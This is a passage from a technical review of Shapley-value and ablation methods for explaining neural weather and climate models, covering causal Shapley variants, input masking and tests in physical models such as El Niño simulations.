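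Refitting the model with one input at a time avoids this error, because the ground signal alone predicts nothing. Martin and Haufe object that single-input models miss effects that depend on combinations of inputs. For example, in data pooled from equal numbers of west-facing and east-facing stations, a westerly wind increases rain at half of them and decreases it at the other half. Wind alone then shows no relation to rain, although it affects rain at every station.

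### Causes of the forecast and causes of the rain

Marginal SHAP measures a causal effect, but only that of a model's inputs on its output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Anyone can change one of those numbers while leaving the others as they are, and this intervention leads exactly to the marginal calculation. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition of SHAP a mistake, and the marginal shortcut, which Lundberg and Lee adopted for convenience, the right method. Because their argument requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the real world, it gives no information about what would happen there if one of them changed.

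Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, try to bring the real world back in. They calculate the value of a subset of inputs as

*v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X*ₛ *= x*ₛ*) ]*

The symbol *do*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means that someone sets the inputs in *S* to their values instead of just observing those values. The remaining inputs then respond as they would in reality. For example, setting the sea surface temperature changes the humidity, but setting the humidity for a day does not change the season.

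In the sea example, suppose a network's forecast is 5 mm times the standardised humidity and ignores sea surface temperature. In the data, humidity is on average 0.6 units higher for each unit of sea surface temperature, and on the day in question both are one unit above average. The table lists the attributions in mm, with sea surface temperature first and humidity second. The asymmetric values in the last column are calculated by adding known causes before their effects.

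| What links sea temperature and humidity | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm water moistens the air | 0 and 5 | 1.5 and 3.5 | 1.5 and 3.5 | 3 and 2 |
| Humid air warms the water | 0 and 5 | 1.5 and 3.5 | 0 and 5 | 0 and 5 |
| The season controls both | 0 and 5 | 1.5 and 3.5 | 0 and 5 | 1.5 and 3.5 |

The network, data and forecast are the same in every row. Only the researcher's assumption about the ocean and the air differs. All three assumptions are partly true, since humid air slows the evaporation that cools the sea.

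Heskes and colleagues also applied their method to bicycle rentals in Washington. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Marginal SHAP values gave almost the same explanation for both days. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. They assumed a causal order that put the season before the weather, which is hard to dispute. But they did not order temperature, humidity and wind among themselves, explaining that "we have no clue how to represent the intricate relations" between them, and a rain study would need those relations.

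Asymmetric Shapley values (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) average a feature's contribution only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. The method can use partial knowledge of the causal order. In a model of personal income, for example, sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value of any feature when it was placed before marital status, occupation and hours worked.

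For a sequence model, time supplies a natural order for the inputs, but the resulting asymmetric values can be misread. Suppose a network uses only today's humidity, again at 5 mm per unit, and humidity has a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next. If both days are one unit above average, the asymmetric values are 4 mm for yesterday and 1 mm for today. A reader might conclude that the network uses past humidity, when yesterday's 4 mm comes entirely from the correlation between the two days. Asymmetric values can also change abruptly when the chosen order reflects no real influence. Heskes and colleagues considered a network whose output is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Each input has a Shapley value of 1/4 when the output is 1. Declaring that one input precedes the other changes the values to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, even though neither input influences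 the other.

Causal Shapley values would not correct the cloud example either, because they explain the forecast, and the forecast depends on *K* regardless of what causes the rain. When the model receives cloud cover alone, the causal Shapley value at *K* = 1 is still 2.4 mm.

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values explain the outcome itself instead of a model's forecast. They measure how informative one input is about the outcome while an intervention holds the others fixed. In the diabetes example, they give carbohydrate no importance. But the method assumes that the data include every common cause, and the cloud example violates this assumption. When cloud cover is the only input, the method also gives it 2.4 mm. Even if the data include exact ascent, cloud cover still gets 1.2 mm on a day with *A* = *K* = 1 because it is a sign of ascent. Ascent gets the full 3 mm, so the two values add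 up to more than the rain.

### The missing causal graph

All these methods need some knowledge of what causes what, usually drawn as a graph with arrows between variables. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for Shapley values, requires the user to specify at least a partial causal order of the variables and, for causal Shapley values, which groups of variables share a hidden common cause. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) concludes that marginal and conditional SHAP both misrepresent the process behind the data, but its alternative requires a known graph. Frye, Rowat and Feige call it "exceedingly rare" to know the full causal model behind a machine-learning dataset.

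The graph for a rain model would be large, because thirty days of seven variables make 210 inputs and 21,945 pairs. Time order gives the direction for most pairs, since today's weather cannot affect yesterday's. It does not give the direction for the 630 same-day pairs, such as temperature and humidity or wind and pressure, which affect each other within hours. Time order also does not show which pairs share a cause missing from the dataset, such as ascent. Heskes and colleagues note that even with a complete graph, the data may not be enough to calculate the effect of every intervention.

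*Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the causal graph from the data with the PC algorithm, which removes the link between two variables if they become independent once others are held fixed. In its usual form, the algorithm assumes that the data contain every common cause. For a rain model, the estimated graph would therefore be least reliable where ascent is missing or poorly known. Frye, Rowat and Feige say that methods for estimating causal graphs vary widely in quality. A partial causal order that a meteorologist can defend, with the season and large-scale circulation before local humidity, seems a safer start, provided the study reports how the attributions change under a second plausible order.

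### Removing an input and retraining

Ablation tests whether an input helps to predict rain by removing it, training a new model and comparing the two models' skill. SHAP and the deletion test keep the trained model as it is, so their results can differ widely from ablation's. For example, the toy model with exact ascent and cloud cover as inputs learns 3*A. Marginal SHAP gives ascent all the credit, and deleting ascent from the trained model ruins the forecast. But a new model trained without ascent uses cloud cover and still explains 80% of the variance. By that measure ascent adds only 20 percentage points, although it causes all the rain.

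Ismaili and colleagues added inputs in groups and also computed SHAP values for their network, which predicts small-scale vertical transport of heat, moisture and momentum over the Gulf Stream. Adding vertical velocity as the last group improved the skill by about 20% for every type of transport, and the components of horizontal divergence were also among the most useful inputs. Yet the SHAP values were fairly small for vertical velocity and extremely small for the divergence components.

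Averaging over all samples hid the role of vertical velocity, because its SHAP values were large in organised heavy precipitation, which made up only 0.3% of the samples. The suggested explanation for the divergence terms is that the trained network relies on moisture and vertical velocity, which carry much of the same information. Someone doing a similar study of rain could therefore find a tiny SHAP value for moisture convergence and wrongly conclude that convergence is of no use to a forecaster.

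Ablation can mislead too, because the gain from an input depends on which inputs the model already has. In the Gulf Stream study, moisture variables greatly improved predictions of both heat and moisture transport when added to the basic dry variables, but only of moisture transport when added after the horizontal gradients of temperature and wind. An input can also help a retrained model because it is easy to learn from. Temperature gradients improved predictions of west-east momentum transport by 49%, although in theory the wind profile already contains much of their information. Ismaili and colleagues suggest that the theory breaks down at these small scales, or that training failed to find the best use of the winds.

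An input can also be useful without being a cause. The vertical velocity input came from a simulation with a 14 km grid, averaged to about 100 km, and its strongest upward values were more than twice those of a comparable simulation on a coarse grid. Ismaili and colleagues suspect that it contains traces of the small-scale motions the network is supposed to predict. Such an input would rank highly in an ablation test, but a coarse climate model could not supply the same information.

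### Networks restricted to physical drivers

Some researchers use SHAP to find suspicious links and then build a network without them. *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON* (Heuer, Schwabe and colleagues, 2023) compares several models trained to replace the convection scheme of a climate model. A U-Net scored best on stored data, but its Shapley values showed that it had learned non-causal links to precipitation. Rain is largely a product of convection, so a network can infer convection from rain without having learned what started the convection. The U-Net performed poorly once it was coupled to the climate model, where its own errors fed back into its inputs. A version without those links ran more stably and gave better precipitation. SHAP identified the suspicious links in this case, but the evidence that they mattered came from the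 coupled runs.

Kühbacher, Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues (2024) automated the choice of inputs in *Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations*. They used a simulated planet covered by ocean and trained one network for each of 65 outputs, including surface precipitation and the heating and moistening at 30 levels. Each network started with 94 inputs. For nine passes through the data, a penalty pushed the weights of the first layer towards zero. They then measured the strength of each input's remaining weights, tried 20 cutoffs, and blocked all inputs below the cutoff that gave the lowest training error. Finally, they tuned the network on the remaining inputs for nine more passes.

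Kühbacher and colleagues compared SHAP values from 1,000 samples for ordinary networks, masked networks and networks from earlier work that selected inputs by causal discovery. In the ordinary networks, temperature in the stratosphere strongly affected the predicted heating and moistening far below. Convection happens mainly in the troposphere, so they explained these links as correlations between levels. The links disappeared in both the masked and the causal-discovery networks, which predicted about as well as the ordinary ones.

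The SHAP comparison is a weaker test than it looks, because a blocked input cannot affect the output and its SHAP value must be zero. The evidence is which inputs the procedure blocked. For moistening in the stratosphere, where the air is cold and dry, it blocked all stratospheric inputs. However, the procedure selects inputs that help to predict, without testing whether they are causes. In the toy case it would keep cloud cover, and with noisy ascent data it would probably keep both inputs.

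When Kühbacher and colleagues retrained on a simulation with a sea surface 4°C warmer, the inputs selected for predicting moistening near 100 hPa shifted upward, as expected if convection reaches higher in a warmer climate. But a mask of inputs selected in the cooler climate would not quite fit the warmer one. Kühbacher and colleagues did not run the networks inside a climate model, and they cite earlier work in which non-causal links had little to do with the instability of such runs. That earlier finding fits poorly with Heuer and colleagues' result, so it remains unclear how much removing such links helps.

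### Testing explanations in the physical model

The most direct test changes the physical system itself. Hui, Abbot and Webber did this in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (October 2026), using the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified physical model of the tropical Pacific ocean and atmosphere. They trained networks on 10,000 simulated years to forecast the sea surface temperature of the eastern equatorial Pacific. At ten months' lead, the networks accounted for more than 95% of its variance. The researchers then explained the forecasts of one extreme El Niño, 4.45°C above normal, and one strong La Niña, 2.14°C below normal.

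Hui and colleagues produced explanations, each a map of weights, with four methods: the gradient, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and a new method, AGOP, which combines gradients from the whole training set. For each method, they took ten ordinary starting states and nudged the physical model nine times over three months, until its state matched the explanation's pattern as strongly as the state before the extreme event had. They then let the model run without nudging for ten months.

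With the AGOP pattern, nine of the ten El Niño runs ended between 4.33 and 4.59°C above normal, and the tenth reached 3.16°C. The nine La Niña runs that could be completed ended between 1.46 and 1.86°C below normal. Every completed run with AGOP or the plain gradient moved the temperature in the intended direction, while GradientSHAP and integrated gradients were less consistent.

GradientSHAP did poorly because an attribution measures how much an input moved the forecast from its baseline, which can differ in sign from the effect of increasing that input. Suppose a rain forecast is standardised humidity minus standardised pressure, and on a stormy day humidity is +1 and pressure is −1. Each input has a SHAP value of +1, because both raise the forecast. But increasing both inputs equally would leave the forecast unchanged, because the higher pressure would cancel the effect of the higher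 humidity. SHAP values therefore cannot be used directly to decide how to change the weather, even when the network is right about the physics. Dividing each value by the input's departure from the baseline would give the correct signs here, but would be unstable for inputs near their baseline.

Passing this test also does not show that the highlighted inputs are causes. To keep the nudges realistic, Hui and colleagues favoured changes that are common in the simulation, so the highlighted variables changed along with the variables that usually accompany them. In the toy case, a nudge of this kind meant only to raise cloud cover by 1 would also raise ascent by 0.8, because the two usually rise together. Rain would increase by 2.4 mm, exactly the SHAP value, and cloud cover would look like a cause.

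The simple average of conditions before the strongest events points to the same problem. It uses no network, yet it cooled the Pacific about as well as AGOP in the La Niña runs and also moved every completed run in the right direction. AGOP produced the most warming in the El Niño runs, so its pattern probably contains some useful information that the average lacks.

A stricter test for rain would be to run a regional weather model twice from the same initial state, changing only the highlighted variable in the second run and holding the other suspected causes fixed. Some combinations of values would be physically out of balance, such as winds that don't match the pressures, so the changes would have to be small or limited to variables that can vary separately. In the toy case, raising cloud cover while holding ascent fixed would leave the rain unchanged.
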